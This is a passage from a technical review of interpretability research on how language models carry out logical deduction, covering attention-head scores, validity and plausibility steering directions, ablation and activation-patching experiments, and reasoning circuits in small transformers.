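The facts don't include whether the bear is quiet. The benchmark's labels treat it as not quiet, so "The bear is fierce" is labelled true. In ordinary logic, these three rules do not establish that conclusion, because the bear might be quiet. A head that tracked ordinary entailment would therefore have no basis for the benchmark's answer. That could push its accuracy on such questions towards 50%, but it wouldn't explain a fall to 24%.

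### Other datasets, tuning and layers

In a further experiment on the DeepSeek model, Tulchinskii and colleagues added FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, to the selection stage. They chose the top five heads by accuracy on PrOntoQA-OOD, on 600 FOLIO questions, or on a mixture of the two, and tested them on PARARULE Plus. They conclude that the mixture finds better heads on average than either dataset alone. Their own table contradicts this unless the reversed heads count as good ones:

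| Heads chosen on | Average accuracy on PARARULE Plus | Average with (22, 16) and (24, 11) reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA-OOD | 49.1% | 57.3% |
| FOLIO | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Mixture | 49.4% | 61.6% |

Two heads, (22, 26) and (18, 1), were in the top five on both datasets. For (22, 26), this is evidence of some generality, since FOLIO's prose differs greatly from sentences about impuses. But (18, 1) averages only 52% on PARARULE Plus, so ranking in the top five on both datasets doesn't guarantee success on another. (The averages here are calculated from the published accuracies, with equal weight for each head and depth.)

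In Llama-3-8B, some heads stay accurate after instruction tuning, but more are accurate in only the base or the tuned model and give constant or random answers in the other. Tuning did not produce the accuracy of the heads that work in both models, but this doesn't show that they track validity, because a head that compares polarities could stay accurate just as easily.

The reversed heads mostly lie in the same layers as the good ones and alternate with them. The linear readout suggests that if the residual stream these heads share contains a strong signal that correlates with the correct answer, many heads will respond to it to some extent, some with a positive sign and others with a negative one. Finding both kinds in one layer is therefore consistent with a signal that lower layers have already computed. Several researchers have looked for validity in the residual stream itself.

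### Validity and plausibility as directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues used 1,280 syllogisms to look for representations of validity in ten Qwen and Gemma models. A syllogism is an argument whose two premises and conclusion connect three terms. The set covers all 64 combinations of premise forms, and half of the conclusions are true in the real world. In a separate task, the models judged whether single statements were true, without any premises.

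To find a direction for validity, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer. They averaged it over the arguments that the model called valid and over those it called invalid, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}.$$

This is the difference-in-means method. If the average activations were (2, 5) for "valid" and (1, 3) for "invalid", $v$ would be (1, 2). Steering means adding or subtracting such a vector in the residual stream while the model runs. For example, adding $v$ to an activation of (1.2, 3.1) gives (2.2, 5.1), which is close to the average for "valid". Steering against the model's verdict flipped nearly every answer in the late layers and almost none in the early layers.

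The arguments are grouped by whether the model classified them as valid, not by whether they were actually valid. The direction therefore represents the model's answers, including its mistakes. It also distinguishes between conclusions that follow from the premises and all those that don't, whereas "false" in PrOntoQA-OOD means that the premises refute the statement.

The direction for plausibility, which here means truth in the real world, is similar to the direction for validity. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64 according to a figure caption, though the main text gives the lower end as 0.48. Two control directions, for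 harmlessness and for whether one category includes another, had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13.

Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged validity often changed its judgment, and adding the validity direction often changed its judgments of plausibility. In nine of the ten models, this worked on more than three-quarters of the examples in at least one layer. The controls make it unlikely that any two yes-or-no tasks would give this result. But "valid" and "true" are closer in meaning than "valid" and "harmless", so part of the overlap may come from the answer words the model is about to print. Replacing them with arbitrary symbols would test that.

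### Content effects with and without written reasoning

The overlap matters because models tend to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones, which is known as a content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure it by comparing accuracies on four groups of arguments:

$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})\right]$$

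For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answering at once, the first difference is 100% − 60.9% and the second is 98.0% − 67.5%, so CE is 0.348. A value of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means that it fully determines the verdict. Written reasoning usually removes most of the effect:

| Model | CE, immediate answer | CE, written reasoning | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy, written reasoning |
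|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.361 | 0.072 | 77.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.348 | 0.095 | 81.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3% | 97.5% |

Models and prompts with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects. But the similarity did not differ significantly between immediate answers and written reasoning, so it can't explain why writing helps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to predict five models' final answers from the residual stream before any reasoning had been written. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction and 0.81 to 1.00 on three other tasks. Models apparently do much of their deduction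 while writing, and a head that reads a verdict in a single pass would miss that part.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by steering. They subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, CE fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Steering spread the errors more evenly but did not uncover a much more accurate verdict. For Qwen3-14B, they report that accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, but another table in the paper gives the same 96.70% for that model with written reasoning, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

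Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built their vector by subtracting the model's average activation for wrong answers from its average for correct ones, using 2,400 syllogisms. They steered in the third quarter of the layers, where probes had decoded validity and plausibility most accurately. At the best steering strength, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, and its content effect, measured somewhat differently, fell from 44 to 6.

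The same method did not help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-3B. Adding the vector generally made models more accurate on invalid arguments, and subtracting it made them more accurate on valid ones. This looks more like a change in how readily the models answer "valid" than in how well they distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

Valentino and colleagues therefore used the activations to choose the sign of the steering. For each new argument, their system found the most similar activations among labelled training examples and steered according to whether most of those examples were valid. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6%. The gain shows that a classifier could predict validity from the activations, but it learned from labelled examples, and the new arguments came from the same syllogistic schemes, so it may have recognised the schemes instead.

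Their tests on PrOntoQA are the most closely related to the study of attention heads, and the vectors from syllogisms transferred poorly. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B. Other ways of reading the residual stream also lose accuracy on new material. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a linear probe for correct reasoning averaged 59.5 over eight tests with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 55.1 for the model's own likelihood. A method that follows the residual stream through the network reached 73.1.

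### What invented words leave open

PrOntoQA-OOD's invented categories largely rule out plausibility as an explanation, but they do not prevent a solver from matching words. *Position* (2025) describes an imaginary model with only two simple mechanisms. One picks the name that has appeared only once, and the other copies whatever followed that name before. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," the model continues with "Sam made dinner". The conclusion is valid, but neither mechanism uses "if" or "then". A head could similarly favour "true" because the words of a statement match words in the premises.

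Polarity also remains a possible explanation, and models do compute it. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models one or three statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim. If the claim was about the same event as one of the statements, the correct answer was "true" when both were affirmative or both negative, and "false" otherwise. If the claim was about a different event, the correct answer was "unknown", and four of the seven models scored below 60% on these claims.

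The researchers tested two of the three successful models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, by replacing parts of the residual stream with activity from another prompt. At the end of the claim, one part controlled whether the model treated the events as matching, and another controlled whether it treated the polarities as agreeing. When the events matched, replacing the second part with its opposite reversed the answer more than 99% of the time.

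The QK-score takes its key at the position that corresponds to the end of the claim. A head could therefore track agreement in polarity there and appear to track validity. Doan and colleagues point out that their own experiment can't distinguish the two when the events match, because agreement then always means "true".

A chain of rules allows us to separate them. Take the premises "Polly is an impus", "Every impus is a shumpus" and "Every shumpus is opaque", with the statement "Polly is opaque". We can change the premises in two ways:

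| Premises | Correct verdict | Last rule and statement agree in polarity? | Same words as the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | Yes | Yes |
| "No shumpus is opaque" replaces the last rule | False | No | Almost |
| "Every shumpus is an impus" replaces the middle rule | Undetermined | Yes | Yes |

Two-answer benchmarks include the change in the second row but not the one in the third. Reversing the middle rule keeps the same words and polarity, but the conclusion no longer follows, because Polly may be an impus without being a shumpus.

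The test doesn't need a third answer word, because for each pair of prompts we would compare the head's margin, $S(\text{true}) - S(\text{false})$, before and after turning the rule round. A head that tracks validity should have a lower margin afterwards if the original statement was true, and a higher one if it was false. For a head that tracks only polarity or shared words, the margin should move in the expected direction about half the time. In longer chains, turning round a different rule each time would show whether the score depends on every hop or only on those nearest the statement.

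## What happens when heads are removed or their activity is replaced

Reversing a rule can show what a head's score tracks, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. Researchers test this by changing the head's output while the model runs. When Tulchinskii and colleagues removed the heads with the best QK-scores from Llama-3-8B, accuracy usually changed by only a few points, and it sometimes rose. Other groups have found small sets of heads whose removal leaves a model almost unable to make deductions. Those heads, however, select a premise or a rule rather than evaluate a conclusion.

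### Deleting, averaging and transplanting

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because it isn't necessarily a neutral value for the rest of the network. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across prompts.

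This difference can decide whether accuracy rises. Take again the model that always answers "true" because its margins are positive even on refuted statements. Suppose one head contributes 1.7 to the margin when the statement is entailed and 1.3 when it is refuted:

| | Entailed | Entailed | Refuted | Refuted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original margins | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 50% |
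| Head set to its mean (1.5) | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Head set to zero | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 100% |

Setting the head's contribution to zero doubles the accuracy, even though that contribution favours the right answers, because it also removes a constant push towards "true". A gain after zero ablation therefore doesn't show that a head was interfering with the deduction. In a model with a different bias, the same shift could lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy can be misleading too.

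Activation patching can run in either direction between a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one, which is altered to require a different answer. Copying a component's clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying its corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether the component's clean activity is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend these two tests over zero and mean ablation, partly because they tend to keep the network closer to states that occur in normal operation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise describes resample ablation as probably the most principled way to ablate, because it substitutes only activity that the network actually produces.

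A component can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose three heads each add 4 to the margin for "true", and everything else adds −3. Removing one head lowers the margin from 9 to 5, so the answer stays the same. If all three heads add nothing in the corrupted run, the margin there is −3, and transplanting any one head from the original run raises it to 1 and flips the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that neither effect sets a limit on the other. The effect of a transplant depends on how much the component's contribution differs between the two prompts, while the effect of removal depends on how much the component contributes to the prompt being tested.

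Other parts of a network can also begin to act as backups only after a head is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the output of individual heads in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the network compensated for part of the lost effect, though usually not all of it. Removing several heads at once makes this compensation harder only if the group includes the backups.

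### Removing the best heads from Llama-3-8B

Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of the 10 or 20 best heads to zero, which is 1% or 2% of the model's 1,024. For comparison, they removed equally many random heads and averaged the results over seven runs. Their text names the model as Llama-3.1-8B, but the captions name Llama-3-8B, and the accuracies without any removal match that model's. For modus ponens, the appendix gives these results, in percent:

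| Hops, distractors | Nothing removed | 10 best | 10 random | 20 best | 20 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 86.3 | 81.4 | 84.7 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| 2, 0 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| 3, 0 | 66.1 | 70.6 | 67.7 | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| 4, 0 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 62.3 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| 5, 0 | 61.0 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| 1, 1 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 83.8 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| 1, 2 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
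| 1, 3 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 62.3 |
| 1, 4 | 61.1 | 58.6 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 60.8 |
| 1, 5 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 60.4 | 64.7 | 66.5 |

The best evidence that these heads matter is that removing 20 of them lowered performance on questions without distractors by 4.6 points, averaged over the five depths, while removing 20 random heads did not lower it. Removing only the ten best heads lowered the average by 0.3 points. These averages are calculated from a table by Tulchinskii and colleagues, who do not publish them. Both losses are far smaller than the collapse they had reported after removing select-and-copy heads from older models on multiple-choice questions.

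With distractors, removing the 20 best heads instead raised accuracy by two to six points at every number of distractors. With five distractors, removing the ten best raised it from 61.1% to 64.5%. On questions that combine several deduction rules, removing the ten best heads raised accuracy by three points or more at three of the five depths and lowered it by less than half a point at the other two.

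Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that the tasks may conflict, so that heads which help with one rule hinder another rule or the filtering of irrelevant premises. A shift in the model's bias toward answering "true" or "false" would explain the gains equally well. Removing 20 random heads also raised accuracy by more than five points with either one or five distractors, even though random heads have no special connection with filtering. Reporting accuracy separately for "true" and "false" questions would show whether the bias had shifted, and mean ablation would largely avoid the problem.

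They conclude that the results for modus ponens suggest a causal relationship between the high-scoring heads and logic processing, and that the small drop points to contributions from other parts of the model. Backup heads may compensate for the selected heads, so a small drop doesn't prove that the selected heads are unimportant. The experiment also left little room for a large drop, because Llama-3-8B normally gets only 61% of five-hop questions right, and random guessing would get 50%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models are almost perfect at five hops, so their accuracy could fall much further.

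### Two versions of the same results

The main text of the paper reports six of the appendix's fifteen conditions, and four of the six don't match. These are the accuracies that differ for the intact model or after removal of the best heads:

| Condition | Heads removed | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop, 1 distractor | None | 86.32% | 73.98% |
| 1 hop, no distractors | 20 best | 79.08% | 82.08% |
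| 2 hops, no distractors | 10 best | 73.40% | 76.17% |
| Mixed rules, 2 hops | 20 best | 60.03% | 57.22% |

The first discrepancy matters most. With one distractor, both versions put accuracy at 73.37% after the ten best heads are removed. That is a 13-point loss if accuracy started at 86.32%, by far the largest effect in the main text, but only a 0.6-point loss if it started at 73.98%. The lower starting figure is almost certainly right. A separate table of the models' own accuracies also gives 73.98% for this condition, and 86.32% is exactly the figure for one hop without distractors, so someone probably copied it from the wrong row.

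After the correction, removing ten random heads appears to improve accuracy in this condition by almost ten points, to 83.80%. In the other fourteen conditions, removing ten random heads never changed accuracy by more than about two points. The figure is close to the 84.66% for ten random heads without distractors, so the random removals may have used those easier questions by mistake. Until someone reruns this condition, the ten-point gap between removing the best heads and removing random ones is not good evidence.

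The two-hop discrepancy has a similar but smaller effect, reducing the loss from 3.0 points to 0.2. The mixed-rule result is a gain of 2.1 points in the main text but a loss of 0.7 in the appendix.

### Three decisions in every written step

Removing heads has much larger effects in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), where the models write out a deduction before answering. Each prompt gives a few worked examples, then lists facts such as "O is true" and numbered rules such as "If O then U". The model writes down the known facts, selects one or two, names a rule, states the result and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until it can answer the question.

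Nguyen and colleagues measured the probability that four models assigned to each token of a correct solution to find the difficult points in this routine. Most of the uncertain tokens belonged to three decisions: which fact to select, whether to stop selecting facts, and which rule to apply. The rest of the solution was mostly predictable text, such as punctuation and copied material.

For each decision, they built pairs of prompts with the same layout and length but a different correct choice. In one pair, the clean solution has just selected the fact I, and the next token should name Rule 4, "If I then A". The corrupted version replaces I with V, so the next token should name Rule 8, "If V then Q". Another kind of pair keeps the same selected fact but moves the required rule to a different number.

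Let $t$ be the correct token in the clean prompt and $\tilde{t}$ the correct token in the corrupted one. The researchers measure the model's preference by the difference $\Delta$ between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(t) - \text{logit}(\tilde{t})$$

They compute $\Delta$ for the clean run, for the corrupted run and for each run with a transplant from the other. The two patching scores are

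$$\text{Suff} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}\to\text{corrupt}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}, \qquad \text{Nec} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{corrupt}\to\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where the arrow gives the direction of the transplant. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and a clean head raises the corrupted run to 1, then Suff is 3/6, or 0.5. The head has restored half of the difference. If the reverse transplant lowers the clean run from 4 to 2.5, Nec is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A low Nec means that the component is highly necessary, which is easy to misread. Nguyen and colleagues discarded pairs in which the denominator was below 0.5, because dividing by a number near zero would have let a few pairs dominate the average.

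The researchers ranked the heads by average sufficiency and tested the top ones on newly generated pairs, transplanting their activity at the token just before the decision. Transplanting about 3% of the heads (30 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) restored nearly all of the difference when the model was choosing a fact or a rule, and roughly 60% to 85% when it was deciding to stop selecting facts. The reverse transplants largely removed the clean preference. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single head restored more than 30% of the difference for rule selection.

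To find heads that read the relevant information, the researchers also transplanted activity at the altered facts or rules. These reading heads lie in earlier layers than the decision heads, which is partly unavoidable because a decision head can use only what earlier layers have written. Most groups of reading heads also had weaker effects than the decision heads, and removing the top ones weakened the clean preference less. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to backup heads that read the same text.

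In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, information about a rule's conditions travels from heads in layers 10 and 12 to heads in layers 13 and 14. The method measures how much one head's effect depends on another, and the information may pass through other components on the way. Heads that choose a rule or a fact are mostly in higher layers. Each decision produces a different token in a separate pass through the network, so the order of the layers doesn't show the order in which the model makes the decisions.

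The results were similar when the solutions used ordinary English sentences instead of symbols. For every role in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least three of the top five heads were the same across formats. But all the formats follow the same sequence of steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads would play these roles in freely written reasoning.

### Near collapse after removing 3% of the heads

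Nguyen and colleagues then set heads to zero throughout the prompt and the written solution. For each decision, they removed the top five reading heads and the top five decision heads, or eight of each in the larger phi-4. Removing the heads for all three decisions took out about 3% of the total. The table gives the resulting accuracy, with the share of outputs that still had the correct format in brackets:

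| Model | Synthetic questions, per step | ProofWriter, final answer | PrOntoQA, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1% (89.6%) | 33.3% (94.2%) | 0.0% (100%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% (8.8%) | 33.3% (1.3%) | 0.0% (2.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.3% (100%) | 34.2% (44.0%) | 0.4% (15.8%) |
| phi-4 | 0.0% (100%) | 41.0% (99.7%) | 35.0% (99.8%) |

Before the removal, about 50% of Llama's steps and 65% of Qwen3-8B's were correct on the synthetic questions. Chance is 33.3% on ProofWriter, which has three possible answers here, and 50% on PrOntoQA, which has two. Guessing therefore doesn't explain PrOntoQA scores far below 50%. Llama scored zero because it kept writing until it reached the length limit and never gave an answer.

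Removing just any 3% of the heads probably would not have this effect, since two controls did far less damage. One removed random heads from anywhere in the model. The other removed the same number from each layer as the main experiment did, which matters because some layers are more sensitive than others. Most outputs from Llama and phi-4 also kept the correct format, which shows that these models could still write fluent solutions. Qwen3-4B lost the format almost entirely, so its zeros are weaker evidence about deduction.

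Removing the heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Removing the heads for one decision barely affected Qwen3-8B and phi-4 but had a larger effect on the other two models. Removing all three groups hurt every model more, though less than on the logic benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the heads are important for deduction but not exclusive to it. They also caution that setting heads to zero can push the network into unusual states, which may account for part of the loss on every benchmark.

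Removing only the ten heads involved in choosing a rule from the selected fact did most of the harm, reducing Llama's accuracy per step to 0.1%. Tulchinskii and colleagues also removed ten heads, from a closely related model with the same number of heads, and lost 0.3 points on average. The comparison is not quite fair, because a written solution uses the heads again for each token and can fail at many more points than a one-word answer. Even so, the heads that best predict the verdict appear far less critical to the answer than the rule-choosing heads are to a written solution.

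### Answers without written steps

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied immediate answers, as Tulchinskii and colleagues did. Their benchmark, PropLogic-MI, asks for the truth value of a logical expression. For instance, if A is true and B is false, then "not A or not B" is true, and changing B to true makes it false. The benchmark has 20,000 such pairs for each of two prompt orders and covers 11 rules of propositional logic, such as De Morgan's laws and double negation. Two-hop questions require the model to evaluate one expression and use its value in another, so a hop here means evaluating an expression, not taking a step along a chain of categories.

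Patching showed that the causal effects concentrate on the tokens that end a segment. When the facts came first, the stated truth values mattered most in the early layers, the last token of the expression in the middle layers and the last token of the question in the late layers. This supports computing the QK-score at the line break after the statement, as a place to look for information about the whole statement. The stated truth values still had some influence in late layers, and this influence tended to be stronger for harder rules.

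Chen and colleagues ranked heads by how much mean-ablating each one hurt the answer, then sorted those with the largest effects into three roles by their attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to the commas between segments. Transmission heads collect information within a segment and pass it to the segment's last token. Fact-retrieval heads attend from the expression or the question to the words "True" and "False" in the facts.

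They then removed the top heads of each role together, again by mean ablation. The outcome is the change in the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. A change of −1 would take a model from certainty about the right answer to indifference. For Qwen3-14B, with the facts first, the changes were:

| Heads removed | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Random heads outside the roles |
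|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

The contrast with random heads is clear in both Qwen3 models. Chen and colleagues also state that fact-retrieval heads consistently matter at least as much as transmission heads, but the table shows that fact-retrieval heads mattered less when they removed 8 or 16 heads.

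The control is weaker than it looks because the researchers drew the random heads from outside the group they had selected for its effect on the answer. This excluded many of the heads whose removal does the most damage. The results show that heads that matter individually also matter together. Drawing the control from all heads in the same layers, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would be a stricter test. The comparison between roles is less affected because all three groups went through the same selection.

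With the facts first, removing eight transmission heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 55.2%, and so did removing eight splitting heads. Removing up to 64 heads made almost no further difference. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 45.2% without eight transmission heads and to 47.0% without eight splitting heads, but removing random heads also damaged it severely. As more heads were removed, its accuracy settled at 41.2% regardless of their role. The models may have started giving the same answer to every question, which would produce identical scores like these, but Chen and colleagues do not report the answers separately. If so, the ablation broke the models' ability to respond to the question at all and cannot show what each role contributes.

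All these analyses are meant to use only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly. That is 75% of the facts-first pairs for Qwen3-8B but 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. The restriction makes patching easier to interpret, since there is a correct answer to restore, but it limits the findings to successful reasoning, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It may also leave many lucky guesses in the weaker models' samples, because a model that guessed on each prompt independently would get both right a quarter of the time. Llama's accuracy of 60.2% before any removal is puzzling, because it should be close to 100%, as Mistral's is, on questions chosen because the model answers them correctly.

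### Earlier circuits for rules and syllogisms

The search for reasoning heads draws on earlier work on circuits, small sets of components that together carry out a task. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave models two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the truth values of A, B and D. The question is about either C or E, so one rule is always a distractor. The models wrote a short proof, and the researchers studied its first token, which has to name the right fact. Mistral-7B gave a correct proof about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%.

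The researchers found four families of heads. One locates the rule that the question is about, another moves that information to the position where the answer begins, a third attends to the relevant facts, and a fourth, the "decision" heads, attends to the token that the model should write. In Gemma-2-9B, they tested the heads' queries, keys and values separately. For example, when they changed the variable in the question, the query of a rule-locating head had a strong effect. When they swapped the positions of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, the rule-locating heads' keys had the strongest effect.

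To test sufficiency, they froze every head outside the circuit to its activity on a prompt that asks about the other rule. With only 13 heads free to respond to the real question, the model recovered 94% of its normal preference for the right token. On the same scale, where 100% is normal and −100% is what they measured with no heads free, the effect of also freezing one family was:

| Heads free to respond | Preference for the right token |
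|---|---|
| All 13 | 94% |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 17% |
| All except the rule-moving heads | −40% |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −97% |
| All except the decision heads | −111% |

The circuit therefore needs every family of heads. The experiment had already disabled all possible backups, however, so it does not establish that the full model would fail if one family were removed. Hong and colleagues also note that longer chains remain to be tested.

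Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) completes syllogisms. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model should assign C a higher probability than B. Some early heads push the model towards B because they complete the phrase as the first premise does. One head in layer 11 counteracts them by suppressing the repeated term, and later heads carry the remaining information to the end of the prompt.

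Kim and colleagues call this an internal error-correction mechanism. It is closer to a checkpoint than the other circuits are, since it stops a wrong conclusion that earlier heads were promoting. But it responds to a repeated word. All 15 forms of syllogism in the study are valid, so the results don't show whether the head would push the model towards an invalid conclusion when a term happens to occur twice.

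Kim and colleagues tested the whole circuit by mean ablation. Removing its heads lowered performance, and keeping only its heads restored performance when the terms were letters or the premises were true. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient, because other heads, which the researchers think carry knowledge about the world, also affect the result. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model reached at least 60% accuracy, but not for most of the forms on which it was less accurate. Llama 3.2 1B showed a compatible pattern, while two small Qwen2.5 models applied the suppression at a different position.

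### Choosing a step and judging a conclusion

The heads that Nguyen and colleagues found are good candidates for carrying out deduction, but the evidence does not show that they act as checkpoints. Both prompts in each pair have a correct continuation. Rule 4 is sound after the fact I, and Rule 8 after V. A head that switches the model from one rule to the other therefore carries information about which rule fits. A solver that always picked a fitting rule would write only valid steps without ever checking a finished one. Finding a head that judges steps would require pairs that contrast a sound step with an unsound one.

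The heads that control when the model stops selecting facts come closest to acting as checkpoints. If the rule is "If M then T", the model can stop after selecting M, but if the rule is "If M and R then T", it has to select R as well. Heads that respond to this difference track whether a rule's conditions are complete, and changing their activity changes whether the model goes on to apply a rule. They are gates in a narrow sense, because they act on the inputs to a step, and a checkpoint for conclusions would have to act on the output.

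In one example, phi-4 made invalid deductions after its selecting heads were removed. Starting from the fact that Rex is a jompus, it cited the rule that every numpus is fruity and wrote that Rex is a numpus, which doesn't follow. It then derived membership of a "pmpus" category that appears nowhere in the premises. Each time, it copied the new category into its list of known facts as though the step were sound. If phi-4 has a separate mechanism for rejecting bad steps, either it failed here or the researchers had removed it along with the selecting heads.

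The most informative experiment on the heads with the best QK-scores would be a transplant. In the prompt about Polly, changing "No zumpus is opaque" to "Every zumpus is opaque" makes the statement "Polly is opaque" true instead of false. An experimenter could run both versions and transplant only the selected heads' keys at the end of the statement, or only their queries at the colon where the model chooses its answer. Hong and colleagues have shown that such separate transplants are practical. If the answer flipped, the model would be using what these heads match on, which zeroing their outputs cannot show. A second pair of prompts, differing in a rule in the middle of the chain that is reversed, would test whether that information concerns the whole deduction or only the word "no". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model to use because researchers have already ranked its heads both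 by QK-score and by their effect on choosing facts and rules, and could check how far the two lists overlap.

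## What small trained transformers and theory say about long deductions

A large pretrained model has too many heads to trace a whole deduction through it, so researchers also train small transformers on a single logical task, often with only one head per layer. They can inspect every attention pattern in these models and work out nearly the complete algorithm. Together with mathematical results on what transformers can compute, these experiments show how a network can follow a long chain of deductions in one pass and how much of that work a single head does.

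### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer model with one head per layer to find paths in 16-node binary trees. The prompt lists the tree's edges, each from a node to one of its children, in shuffled order, and then gives a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The model has to write the path from root to goal, and it got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

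The model finds the path by backward chaining, which means climbing from the goal towards the root. Every node has only one parent, so climbing never involves a choice, whereas at a node with two children, nothing nearby shows which child leads to the goal. The first layer copies each edge's start node to the position of its end node, so one position holds the whole edge. In the next layers, "deduction heads" find the edge that ends at the current node and copy its start node to the last position in the prompt. If the tree contains the edges 3→8, 8→5 and 5→11 and the goal is 11, layer 2 fetches 5, layer 3 fetches 8 and layer 4 fetches 3. A model with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ edges this way, which is five here.

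To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head's output encodes only that node, the swap should not hurt the model's performance, and on paths of up to five edges it barely did. This method, called causal scrubbing, tests what a head's output represents as well as whether it matters.

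For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, and merges them at the end. Replacing the activity at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges and a large effect on paths of more than five. As a fallback, the final two layers favour children of the current node that are not leaves. This heuristic is often right, so the model's answers don't show when it has reached its limit. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the training prompts used random orders.

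Writing out the steps does not remove the need to look ahead. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) trained a two-layer model without MLPs to write its path through a tree. The model reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the training data when the path went from leaf to root, but only 54% after fifty passes when it went from root to leaf.

### Guessing first, then following the chain

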